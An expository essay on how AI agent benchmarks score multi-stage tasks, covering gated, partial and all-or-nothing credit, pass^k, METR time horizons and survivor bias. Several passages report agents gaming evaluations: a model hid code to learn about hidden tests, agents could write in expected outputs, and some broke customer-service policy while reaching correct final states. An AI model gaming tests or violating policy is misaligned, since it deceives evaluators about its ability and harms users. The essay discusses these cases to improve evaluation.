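Here *w* is a stage's weight, *W* is the sum of the weights, and *c* is the stage's credit, from 0 to 1. *G* is the set of gating stages, and *S* is 1 for a gate that passed and 0 for one that failed. One failed gate makes the product 0 for every later stage, so a stage's weighted credit counts only if every earlier gate passed.

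Suppose a run has four equally weighted stages, where the first passes, the second scores 0.6 without passing, the third fails with no credit, and the fourth gets full credit. With no gates, the run scores (1 + 0.6 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.65. If the third stage is a gate, the fourth gets no credit and the score falls to 0.4.

In the binary special case, every stage is a gate and earns either full credit or none. The score is then the share of the total weight that the run collected before its first failure. If *k* is the number of stages passed before that failure, or *M* if no stage fails,

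$$
R=\frac{w_1+\dots+w_k}{W}
$$

The example run fails at its second stage and scores 1/4. If the designer puts all the weight on the last stage, the formula gives 1 when every stage passes and 0 otherwise, so all-or-nothing scoring is an extreme form of gating.

The general formula lets a failed gate keep its own partial credit, because the product for each stage covers only the gates before it. *HEPTABench* also gives a shorter version, described as equivalent, that adds up only the stages before the first failed gate. The two give different scores when a gate fails with partial credit. Read literally, the shorter version also leaves out the last stage of a flawless run. Anyone who reuses the score should use the general formula or state which one they used.

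The only gate in *HEPTABench*'s two sets of experiments is that the agent must submit valid answer files. One set requires a six-stage calculation in which a particle's decay rate helps determine how many decays a detector should see. An agent that reports a wrong decay rate can still earn full credit for the number of detections. In the other set, the agent failed to submit valid files in one of 240 trials.

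This restraint is sensible for these tasks. The grader compares the number of detections with the reference at 48 combinations of settings, and an agent is unlikely to match all of them by luck. An agent that does match them probably got the earlier physics right too, even if it wrote down the decay rate incorrectly. A gate is most useful when an agent could easily pass the later check by luck.

### Gates that follow dependencies

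A gate on every later stage denies credit for correct work that didn't depend on the failed stage. In the accounts task, the agent that got the revenue wrong scored 1/4 under the first-failure gate, because the invoice count, which it got right, came last. If the designer had put the invoice count before the revenue, the same work would have scored 2/4.

A dependency graph removes this arbitrary effect of order, but someone has to decide what each check depends on. Ren and colleagues connect 5,370 checks with 6,167 arrows across 30 pieces of software, a little over one prerequisite per check on average. If an arrow is missing, a check can pass even though something it depends on failed. The agent can also lose credit for correct work if the graph includes an arrow that doesn't belong.

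They also use a looser standard for opening a gate than *Mind2Web 2* does. A prerequisite counts as passed if it ran cleanly and scored above 0, so a check made up of five steps needs only one working step. A trivial fault is therefore less likely to block a large part of the software, but some later checks will run on functions that barely work.

Hao and colleagues apply their gates after the marking. An AI judge reports whether the final work satisfies each criterion, and the credit for criterion *i* is then

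$$
\tilde m_i=m_i\prod_{j\in D_i}\tilde m_j
$$

where *m* is 1 if the judge found the criterion satisfied and 0 if not, and *D* is the set of criteria it depends on. The formula multiplies by the credit of the earlier criteria and not by the judge's original verdicts, so a failure travels down the whole chain. If B depends on A and C depends on B, an agent that fails only A loses the credit for all three.

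They then sort the criteria into groups, some of which contain essential criteria. Suppose A, B and C share a group with an unrelated criterion, D. If A fails, the group gets 1/4, or 0 if A is essential. Other groups keep their points unless something in them depends on A, so with a second, perfect group of equal weight, the total would be 5/8 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Groups with essential criteria can carry no more than half of the total weight, which limits how much of the score is lost when they get 0. Hao and colleagues choose runs to train on separately, requiring every mandatory criterion to pass.

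An evaluator can calculate the score with and without gates from one set of results, because the judge has marked everything. Ren and colleagues can't do this because they never run a check whose prerequisite failed. They lose very little when software doesn't start, since nearly all the missing results would be errors. For written work, marking everything first seems clearly better, because the later parts can still be read and may contain the only evidence of a skill.

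### What a blocked stage counts for

Ren and colleagues label a blocked check as skipped, give it 0 points and keep its maximum points in the denominator. Dropping the check from both the numerator and the denominator can reward an agent for failing early, although it sounds fairer because nobody tested the function.

In a 100-point task, file checks might be worth 5 points, starting the application 10, and checks that need a running application 85. One agent writes acceptable files, but its application never starts. A second agent writes acceptable files, starts the application, and earns 10 of the remaining 85 points.

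| | Points earned | Blocked checks count as 0 | Blocked checks dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application never starts | 5 | 5/100 = 5% | 5/15 = 33% |
| Application starts and mostly fails | 25 | 25/100 = 25% | 25/100 = 25% |

If blocked checks are dropped, the agent with no working software scores higher, because only the second agent got far enough to be tested on the hard parts. Averages across tasks would also be distorted, because each agent's score would be based on a different set of checks, and the weakest agents would have the easiest sets.

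This is a practical concern in software tests. Ren and colleagues examined 480 units of functionality from two agents and found that the software had never run stably in 63.5% of them. Dropping everything that depended on running software would have left scores based mostly on preliminaries.

They drop a check only when the AI judge is unavailable, because the outage is not the agent's fault. The check's points are then left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the score. The program logs the missing points so readers can see how much of the rubric went unmarked.

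Their explanation of the skipped label is less convincing. They write that it keeps a basic error from being penalized at every later check. That is true of the diagnosis, which lists one root cause instead of a hundred failures. But the score still includes every repeated penalty, because a skipped check, like a failed one, adds 0 to the numerator and its full points to the denominator.

The zeros also affect the scores for individual skills. The best agent scored 8.79% on business logic, but that score counts both logic that failed its tests and logic that was never tested as zeros. It is a fair measure of how much working logic the agent delivered, but a poor measure of how well the agent writes logic. Evaluators who want to measure the latter can add the success rate among the checks that ran, but they should still report the overall score.

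### The objection that gates erase progress

*PPT-Eval* borrowed the tree of critical and non-critical nodes for its presentation-editing tasks, but rejected the method of combining scores. In its main example, an agent had to add a virtual processor labelled vCPU4 to a slide. The agent drew the new circle but put it in the wrong place, and did not update a second diagram showing how the processors share time. Gate-then-average scores this attempt 0, the same as an untouched file.

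The modified rule averages the critical children and then subtracts a penalty for failures among the non-critical ones:

$$
s=\max\{0,\ \bar s_{\text{crit}}-0.3\,(1-\bar s_{\text{non}})\}
$$

The two barred terms are the average scores of the critical and non-critical children. If a node has children of only one kind, its score is their average. Suppose the vCPU4 attempt is graded on three critical checks, for the circle, its position and the second diagram, and one non-critical check that the agent left the other slides alone. The agent passes the circle check and the non-critical check, so it scores 1/3 under the modified rule. If it had also damaged another slide, it would score 1/3 − 0.3, or about 0.03.

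*PPT-Eval* keeps one benefit of a gate, since an agent that does nothing still gets 0. The agent passes the check for leaving other slides alone, but under this rule non-critical checks can only subtract points.

*Mind2Web 2*, however, uses "critical" for nodes that are conditions for earning points and "non-critical" for nodes that supply the points, while *PPT-Eval* reverses these labels. A designer who moved the furniture task from one rule to the other without changing its labels would get odd results.

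| Answer | Gate-then-average | Modified rule |
|---|---|---|
| vCPU4: one of three critical checks passed, no other damage | 0 | 0.33 |
| Furniture: within budget, four of five items suitable | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Furniture: within budget, nothing suitable | 0 | 0.7 |
| Furniture: over budget, all five items suitable | 0 | 0 |

The modified rule gives 0.7 to an agent that found no suitable furniture. The designer would have to label the furniture as critical to get sensible scores from this rule. Designers therefore have to choose the formula and the labels together, and comparing two formulas on one set of labels is biased against one of them.

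*PPT-Eval* tested its rubrics on 30 tasks for which people had prepared attempts at various stages of completion. The scores agreed well with the intended order (Kendall's tau-b rank correlation of 0.77). This is good evidence for the rubrics as a whole, but it is weak evidence against gating because the test set was built assuming that any attempt meeting some of the requirements should score above 0, which is the point in dispute.

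A better argument comes from the results. Claude 4.5 Opus completed 45% of the tasks and averaged 0.57 overall, so its unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 0.22. Human participants completed 80% and averaged 0.90, so their unsuccessful attempts averaged about 0.5. When people failed, they had usually come much closer to completing the task than the model had when it failed, and a rule that set most of these attempts to 0 would hide that difference.

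The hidden progress matters only if someone can use it. Someone can move a misplaced circle to the right spot and keep the rest of the work, but the address of the wrong author is useless. In the accounts task, it depends on what the agent delivers. If the agent reports a tax of 100,000 as a bare number, anyone who corrects the revenue has to calculate the tax again. If it delivers a spreadsheet with a working formula, correcting the revenue cell also corrects the tax. Gating suits the bare number but is too harsh for the spreadsheet.

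### Who chooses the gates

A single label can affect the score more than most of the agent's work does. If the designer of the furniture task had marked the wardrobe as critical, the answer that scored 0.8 would have scored 0. *HEPTABench* calls for any comparison to identify the rubric used.

Language models now write many of the first drafts of scoring scripts. For *Mind2Web 2*, a model wrote the drafts and people refined them in two stages. *PPT-Eval* had six people revise its drafts and check each other's work, which took about 150 hours. They also simulated attempts at different levels of completion to see whether the scores made sense, which is probably the most direct way to catch a badly placed gate. In *CAP*, a test of browser agents on 420 tasks, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and have a model generate the scoring tree automatically from checkpoints attached to each task.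 Writing that many scripts by hand would take a great deal of work, but an automatic system can repeat one mistaken idea of what is essential across hundreds of tasks.

Hao and colleagues use AI agents for the drafting as well, and add a reviewer that sees only the rubric and what the agent under test will see. The reviewer checks that every criterion follows from the request and the files, which should catch any gate based on a requirement the agent couldn't have known about. Ren and colleagues deal with the same problem by giving agents detailed requirements, averaging 4,363 lines, and a separate list of conventions such as how many results to show on a page. They also accept a task only if the original open-source software passes every check, which proves that at least one correct solution can pass every gate, but not that all correct solutions will.

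An agent may reach a valid result by a route the designer did not foresee. The physics task in *HEPTABench* has a stage that records whether the agent saved a file of simulated particles, but an agent could run the simulation without saving that file. If the stage were a gate, that agent would lose all credit for a correct final answer. *HEPTABench* gives the stage no weight and does not use it as a gate, so it adds information to the record without affecting the score.

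The simplest way to avoid rejecting valid solutions is to gate on results and ignore the method. *PPT-Eval* compares the original presentation with the edited one, regardless of which menus or programs the agent used. Some of its checks use a language model to judge whether a new title has the right meaning, since many wordings would be acceptable. These checks accept more valid solutions, but they rely on the model's judgment.

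Another protection is to count a correct later result as proof of the earlier stages. This is safe only if the agent could not have guessed or copied the result. In the accounts task, a correct tax figure after a wrong revenue total could have been copied or could come from two errors that cancel out, so the evaluator has to read the log before deciding whether the gate should have withheld credit for the tax stage.

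## The case for all-or-nothing scoring

Defenders of all-or-nothing scoring argue that a user usually needs the finished result, so partial credit measures something the user didn't ask for. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on customer service, including support for people whose phones have stopped working. A phone might be in airplane mode with roaming disabled, for example. Barres and colleagues checked that each phone task stays unsolved until every fix is in place. If agents were scored by the number of fixes, one that fixed only one of two faults would score 1/2, even though the customer still couldn't get online.

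A finished result is also often easier to check than the steps that led to it. An agent can ask its questions in any order and look up the same record in several ways, and a marker who gives credit for steps has to decide which of these count. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, avoided this problem by writing each customer's instructions so that only one final state of the company's database would be correct. A program can then score the agent by comparing its final database with the correct one. Preparing the tasks this way was slow. They ran an agent more than 40 times on each retail task and checked for ambiguous instructions in every task where it rarely or never succeeded.

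Partial scores also need weights, which are hard to justify. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights the parts of a task equally by default and gives the final goal more weight "when needed", which leaves the decision to the designer. The weights also have to keep agents from collecting easy points. Agents can see some of the checks and might pass them by writing in the expected outputs, so the benchmark gives those checks little weight. All-or-nothing scoring needs no weights and gives no credit for easy points alone, but someone still has to list what is required, and one faulty item on the list can fail correct work.

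All-or-nothing scoring does not stop an agent from attacking the final check. METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated the runs where it detected cheating.

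### τ-bench and τ²-bench

In one of Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop's policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. The customer wants to know how much each option would save and will choose the one that saves more. The agent has to find the order, read the policy, calculate the two savings (54.04 and 41.64), and process the return.

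The score is the product of two numbers, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. An agent that processes the right return but omits the required figure 41.64 therefore scores 0.

*τ²-Bench* adds phone support tasks, in which a language model plays the customer and controls the phone, and the agent has to give instructions. A program combines faults from 15 groups into 2,285 possible tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. An agent passes if the final state meets all of the task's conditions, such as the phone having service. The benchmark can also check individual actions and what the agent said, but it scores the phone tasks only on the final state.

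GPT-4.1 passed 74% of the retail tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the phone tasks. Both GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored close to zero on phone tasks that needed more than seven actions. These scores alone do not show what went wrong, so Barres and colleagues changed the test while keeping the same scoring. When the agent operated the phone itself, GPT-4.1's pass rate was 18 points higher and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in guiding the customer. Giving the agent the full list of required actions helped o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. An evaluator can therefore diagnose failures without awarding partial credit, although this requires extra runs.

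Other benchmarks apply the rule to different evidence. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix 500 real software problems, and a fix counts only if it passes all the hidden tests, according to *TRACE* (2026). In *T1-Bench* (2026), a conversation passes only if the agent makes every tool call in the reference solution, with the right inputs and outputs. An agent could therefore fail after helping the user by a different route, a problem that checking the final state helps avoid.

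### Succeeding on every attempt

A company that uses an agent for customer service needs it to handle the same request correctly many times. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter measure, written pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* separate attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If the evaluator runs a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, the estimate is

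$$
\text{pass}^{k}=\text{average over tasks of}\ \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}
$$

An agent's pass^k is the share of possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds on three of four attempts, its pass^1 is 75%. Its pass^2 is 50%, because three of the six possible pairs contain two successes. Its pass^4 is 0, because the only set of four attempts includes the failure.

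A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@2 is 100%, because every pair of attempts contains a success. This measure suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep one that works, but a later success doesn't help a customer whose flight the agent has already cancelled by mistake.

In Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on one attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If every task were equally hard, with a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be only about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which the 61% average doesn't show.

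*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the single-attempt success rate. The ratio is 1 if the agent either always or never succeeds at each task. It doesn't measure how many tasks the agent can do, so an agent that reliably solves one task in a hundred and always fails the rest also gets a ratio of 1.

### Time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it is expected to complete at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's time-horizon estimates are probably the best-known use of pass-or-fail scoring in AI evaluation, although some of the tasks behind them originally had graded scores.

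*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and turned each graded score into a pass or a fail by comparing it with human work. For HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks, the pass mark is the score the human testers were trying to reach. RE-Bench consists of AI research tasks rated at eight hours each, and its pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A model that scores slightly below that average fails, as does one whose program never runs.

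METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes version 1.1 of the method, which keeps this approach with more tasks. A model attempts each of 228 tasks several times, and human reviewers re-score runs in which it seems to have cheated. METR then fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

$$
p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}
$$

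Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If a model's 50% horizon is two hours, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes when *β* is 1 and one hour when *β* is 2.

The fitted curve can lower a model's 50% horizon when its record improves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, which raised the estimate for long tasks.

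A few tasks can also change the estimate a lot. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, and most of the change came from RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. We can't tell from the pass rates whether the newer model did far better work or only slightly better work that crossed the pass mark.

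METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Evaluators who want evidence of near-perfect reliability therefore have to get it from repeated attempts at a narrower job, such as customer service.

At the other end of the scale, METR warns that version 1.1 is unreliable above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented newer results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Deciding whether that kind of work passes depends on expert opinion, so all-or-nothing scoring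 largely loses the advantage of an easily checked result.

### Near misses

The main objection to all-or-nothing scoring is that a near miss counts the same as no progress, which is why *OSWorld 2.0* gives partial scores. The benchmark also reports complete successes, which become rarer as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 completed 6 of the 25 tasks that people were expected to finish in under 45 minutes, but none of the 17 that were expected to take people the longest.

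Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to address this. It has 46 long tasks, such as reproducing a research result or repairing a robot's mapping software. When a run ends, a program examines the files, test results and other evidence, and scores each subtask from 0 to 1. The task score is the weighted average of the subtask scores. This is a form of answer-key partial credit.

They tested 17 models in a total of 782 runs. Only 50 runs scored at least 0.95, their usual pass mark. Another 241 scored below 0.05, and the other 491 fell in between. Pass-or-fail scoring treats those 491 runs the same as the 241 that achieved almost nothing. The table shows some models that pass-or-fail scoring separates poorly.

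| Model | Tasks scoring at least 0.95, of 46 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 | 0.51 |
| GLM 5.2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both have zero passes, but Kimi K2.6 had five runs between 0.75 and 0.95, and its average score is two and a half times Grok 4.20's, which looks like a real difference. The gap between GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.4 is less convincing, because each model attempted each task only once and a few lucky runs could explain it. Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between pass rate and average score was 0.74, so the two measures rank the models similarly but not identically.

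Partial scores also showed how runs failed. About four-fifths of the unresolved runs that Li and colleagues classified ran out of time, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. In 14 other runs, the agent stopped by itself with a score of at least 0.75, apparently treating the task as finished. Li and colleagues blame poor self-checking, but seven models stopped on the same task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87, so its instructions may also have left a requirement unclear.

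The same results can be used to defend all-or-nothing scoring. When Li and colleagues raised the pass mark from 0.95 to 1, the average pass rate fell from 6.4% to 3.2%, so about half of the runs that had passed were incomplete. Grok 4.5 went from passing 13 tasks to passing 9, and ten models passed none. Whether a run that scores 0.95 is good enough depends on which check it failed, and readers can't tell that from the total. Low scores are ambiguous too, because an agent can earn some points for correct file formats and simple examples without solving the main problem.

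### Strict scores and sudden jumps

All-or-nothing scores can also distort how progress looks over time. Researchers had noticed that some abilities seemed to be missing from small language models and then appear suddenly in larger ones, and they called these *emergent abilities*. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that strict scoring creates most of these jumps.

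A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. Suppose the chance *p* of getting each token right rises smoothly as models get larger. If an answer needs *L* correct tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of a completely correct answer is about *p* to the power *L*. For a five-digit answer, as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent, but the approximation produces curves much like the published ones.

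"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring method, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models on arithmetic. As model size increased, scores for the same answers jumped when only an exact match counted, but improved smoothly when based on how many digits needed changing. With more test questions, even the small models got some answers exactly right, so their earlier zeros had come partly from tests too short to detect rare successes. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two strict measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

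Several replies accept the arithmetic but argue that it doesn't explain everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the right answer in two multiple-choice exams. This measure has no pass mark, yet performance still began to improve only after the models' general prediction error fell below a certain level. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) objects to the replacement measure because, on a word-unscrambling task, the number of changes needed to correct an answer was a poor guide to whether the answer was right, which is what people usually want to know.

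*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed in their random starting points. On addition problems, the models fell into two groups, one good and one bad, instead of spreading out around an average. The groups remained when a continuous measure, the model's error on its worst token, replaced the strict score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes under continuous measures.

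However, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of thousands of models that found the classic sharp jump on none of its twelve benchmarks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats whether these abilities appear suddenly as contested. Strict scoring probably exaggerates many jumps, but some models do seem to acquire a skill abruptly.

Because an agent must succeed at every stage to pass, its pass rate can stay near zero for a long time while every stage improves, and then climb quickly. The climb matters to users, who can now delegate the whole job, but it is poor evidence that the underlying skills appeared suddenly.

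Schaeffer and colleagues' second experiment also suggests that all-or-nothing scoring can detect early progress if each model makes many more attempts. Arithmetic attempts are cheap enough for this, but Li and colleagues' agent runs cost about $10.80 each on average. A thousand attempts by one model would cost roughly $11,000, and a success rate of one in ten thousand would probably still look like zero.

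### A correct result reached the wrong way

A score that checks only the final state can pass an agent that broke the rules along the way. Yao and colleagues concede this about their own score. An agent might break the shop's policy by processing the right return without asking the customer to confirm it, and the database would look the same as if it had asked. An agent that does nothing can also pass a task where the right response is to refuse, because refusing and doing nothing both leave the database unchanged, unless the task also requires it to tell the customer something.

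*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of the *τ²-Bench* airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8–17% of the agents' database changes violated policy even though the final state was correct. These violations matter because they might cause harm in other cases. An agent that doesn't check whether a customer is entitled to a refund gets the right result only when the customer is entitled to one.

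An AI judge that reads the whole conversation can still pass a run that should fail. Im ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on the airline and retail tasks. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation against policy. The final-state check failed the run because the database was wrong, but the judge passed it because the conversation ended politely. Human reviewers confirmed 11 such forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations, and the main judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what information it received. A stronger judge still passed six. When Im gave that judge the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

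A simple program caught all 11 by checking whether the agent had changed the database in a task where no change was allowed. It had an advantage over the judges because it used the benchmark's answer key to identify those tasks. It could not detect the violations that Rabinovich and colleagues found, in which the agent made the right change after skipping a required step. An evaluator can catch those by adding the step to the list of requirements and searching the log for it, so that a return without the customer's confirmation scores 0 even if the database is correct.

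## What each rule estimates, with numbers

A simple mathematical model makes it easier to see how the scoring rules differ. Suppose a task has *n* stages, each using the result of the one before. An agent does a stage correctly with probability *p* if its input is right and with probability *q* if its input is wrong. Work on a wrong input counts as correct if a follow-through marker would accept it, as when the agent correctly takes 20% of the wrong revenue total. Assume that *p* and *q* are the same at every stage, that earlier stages affect a stage's chance of success only through whether its input is right, and that the agent never repairs an earlier error.

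The agent finishes the task only if it gets all *n* stages right, so its expected all-or-nothing score is *p*ⁿ. A gate that stops at the first failure gives credit for stage *k* only if the first *k* stages are all right, which has probability *p* to the power *k*. With equal weights, the expected score is the average over the stages:

$$
\text{gate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}p^{k}
$$

An answer key gives the same expected score in this model, apart from lucky matches, because every result after an unrepaired error is wrong.

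Under follow-through there are two ways to get credit for stage *k*. Either the agent has made no error so far and gets this stage right too, or it has already made an error and handles its wrong input correctly. Adding the two probabilities and averaging gives

$$
\text{follow-through}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[p^{k}+\left(1-p^{k-1}\right)q\right]
$$

If the agent is equally good at every stage whatever happened earlier, *q* equals *p* and the formula simplifies to *p*. If a wrong input always ruins the next stage, *q* is 0 and the formula becomes the one for the gate. The table shows the scores for a task with ten stages.

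| *p* | *q* | All-or-nothing | Gate | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

The all-or-nothing score is the chance of finishing the task. The gate score, multiplied by ten, is the average number of stages the agent completes before its first failure, so an agent with *p* = 0.9 completes about 5.9 stages. The follow-through score is the average success rate per stage, but it mixes the two kinds of skill. The agents in the last two rows have almost the same follow-through score, although one finishes three times as often as the other.

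The mix also depends on the length of the task. At *p* = 0.9, an agent works from a wrong input in 35% of the stages of a ten-stage task, 56% of a twenty-stage task and 90% of a hundred-stage task. If *q* is 0.6, its follow-through score falls from 0.80 to 0.73 to 0.63, although its skills are the same. On very long tasks, follow-through credit mostly measures how well an agent continues from its own mistakes. With gating, the same agent completes about nine stages on average before its first failure on any long task, so its score on a hundred-stage task is only 0.09.

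Real agents sometimes repair errors, which makes their chance of finishing higher than *p*ⁿ. Experiments are needed to measure how often they do so and how large *q* is.

### The same improvement under each rule

Suppose a new version of an agent fails half as often at each stage, so that *p* and *q* both rise from 0.8 to 0.9. All three scores accurately reflect this improvement, but on the ten-stage task the all-or-nothing score more than triples, the gate score rises by almost two-thirds, and the follow-through score rises by only an eighth.

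A bigger change in the score is not always easier to detect, so the last column of the table divides the change by its standard error for 100 runs of each version of the agent. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the measured change.

| Rule | Old version | New version | Change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
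| Gate | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 4.6 |
| Follow-through | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 6.3 |

The follow-through score changes least, but it is also much less noisy because each run provides ten separate results instead of one. This advantage is largest under the assumptions used here, which are that the agent does equally well on right and wrong inputs and that every instance of the task is equally hard.

It can also matter which stage improves. If the success rate is 0.8 at all ten stages and one stage improves to 0.9, the all-or-nothing score rises from 0.107 to 0.121 and the follow-through score from 0.80 to 0.81, whichever stage it is. The gate score rises from 0.357 to 0.402 if the first stage improves, but only to 0.358 if the last one does. A developer who wanted to raise a gate score would therefore work on the early stages first, even if users cared most about the last one.

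### Why conditional rates multiply

In practice, success rates differ between stages, so evaluators often report conditional stage success for each one. *I2O2I-Nav* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports these rates together with all-or-nothing and gate scores for the same runs. A simulated robot has to leave a building, follow a route outdoors, enter another building and find an object there, such as a coffee counter. Each stage starts wherever the robot ended the last one, and the mission ends at the first failure.

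The two systems compared use the same navigation models. One is a fixed chain, which moves on whenever the current model signals that it has finished. The other is an agent that checks whether each stage is complete and can retry it if it isn't. The percentages in the first four rows are shares of the missions that had completed the previous stage.

| | Fixed chain | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Left the building, of 174 missions | 52 (29.9%) | 79 (45.4%) |
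| Reached the outdoor goal | 35 (67.3%) | 63 (79.7%) |
| Entered the right building | 10 (28.6%) | 33 (52.4%) |
| Found the object | 2 (20.0%) | 7 (21.2%) |
| All-or-nothing score | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Gate score | 14.2% | 26.1% |

The four conditional rates multiply to the all-or-nothing score. For the agent,

$$
\frac{79}{174}\times\frac{63}{79}\times\frac{33}{63}\times\frac{7}{33}=\frac{7}{174}
$$

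Each numerator cancels the next denominator. This is only counting, so it holds even if success at one stage makes success at the next more or less likely.

Multiplying success rates from separate tests assumes that the stages are independent. Shu and colleagues also tested each stage separately, and the agent succeeded in 45.5%, 76.0%, 51.0% and 40.5% of attempts. Those rates multiply to 7.1%, but the agent finished only 4.0% of full missions. It did about as well on the first three stages in full missions as in the separate tests, but its success at the fourth, finding the object, fell by almost half. One possible reason is that a full mission has a single budget of 800 actions, so the agent may have had few left when it began searching.

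The same calculation for the fixed chain gives 1.2%, close to its real score of 1.1%, but the match is a coincidence. In full missions the chain entered buildings about twice as often as in the separate test (28.6% against 14.5%) and found objects about half as often (20% against 38%), so the two differences cancelled out. Shu and colleagues warn that such products are neither predictions of the full score nor bounds on it.

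Conditional rates also rest on fewer runs as a task goes on. Only ten of the fixed chain's missions reached the final search, and two of those succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. The similar final rates of 20.0% and 21.2% are therefore weak evidence that the two systems are equally good at finding objects. If no run reaches a stage, its conditional rate is undefined.

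### Survivors are not a random sample

Even with plenty of runs, conditional rates can mislead, because the runs that reach a late stage tend to be the easy ones. Suppose an agent's success rate is 0.95 at every stage on half the instances of a task and 0.5 at every stage on the other half. At the first stage its average success rate is 0.725. The easy instances then make up about two-thirds of the survivors, so the success rate at the second stage is

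$$
\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95^2)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5^2)}{0.725}\approx 0.795
$$

It rises to 0.85 at the third stage and 0.95 at the tenth, by which point almost no hard instances are left. In this example, the later stages are no easier and the agent does not improve as it works, though a reader could infer either from these rates.

Multiplying the conditional rates still gives the correct completion rate, 30% of ten-stage tasks. An evaluator who measured a rate of 0.725 on the first stage and assumed the other nine had the same rate would predict 4%. Differences between tasks had a similar effect on GPT-4o's pass^8 in *τ-bench*.

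Survivor bias can also make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a developer gives this agent a tool that lets it pass the first stage every time. All the hard instances now reach the second stage, so the success rate there falls from 0.795 to 0.725. The agent is as good at the second stage as before, and the share of runs that pass both stages has risen from 0.58 to 0.725.

The same problem affects comparisons between systems. The navigation agent reached the final search in 33 missions and the fixed chain in ten. If the extra missions were harder, equal success rates would mean the agent was better at searching. Gold-input testing avoids this bias because every instance reaches the stage under test. Without gold inputs, an evaluator can compare the two systems on the instances where both reached the stage, although there may be very few.

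### Test theory for items with steps

People who design exams worked on scoring questions with several steps long before AI evaluators did. Their main tool is *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that treat each answer as depending on the test taker's ability and the item's difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a person of ability *θ* answers an item of difficulty *δ* correctly with probability

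$$
F(\theta-\delta)=\frac{e^{\theta-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta-\delta}}
$$

A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right.

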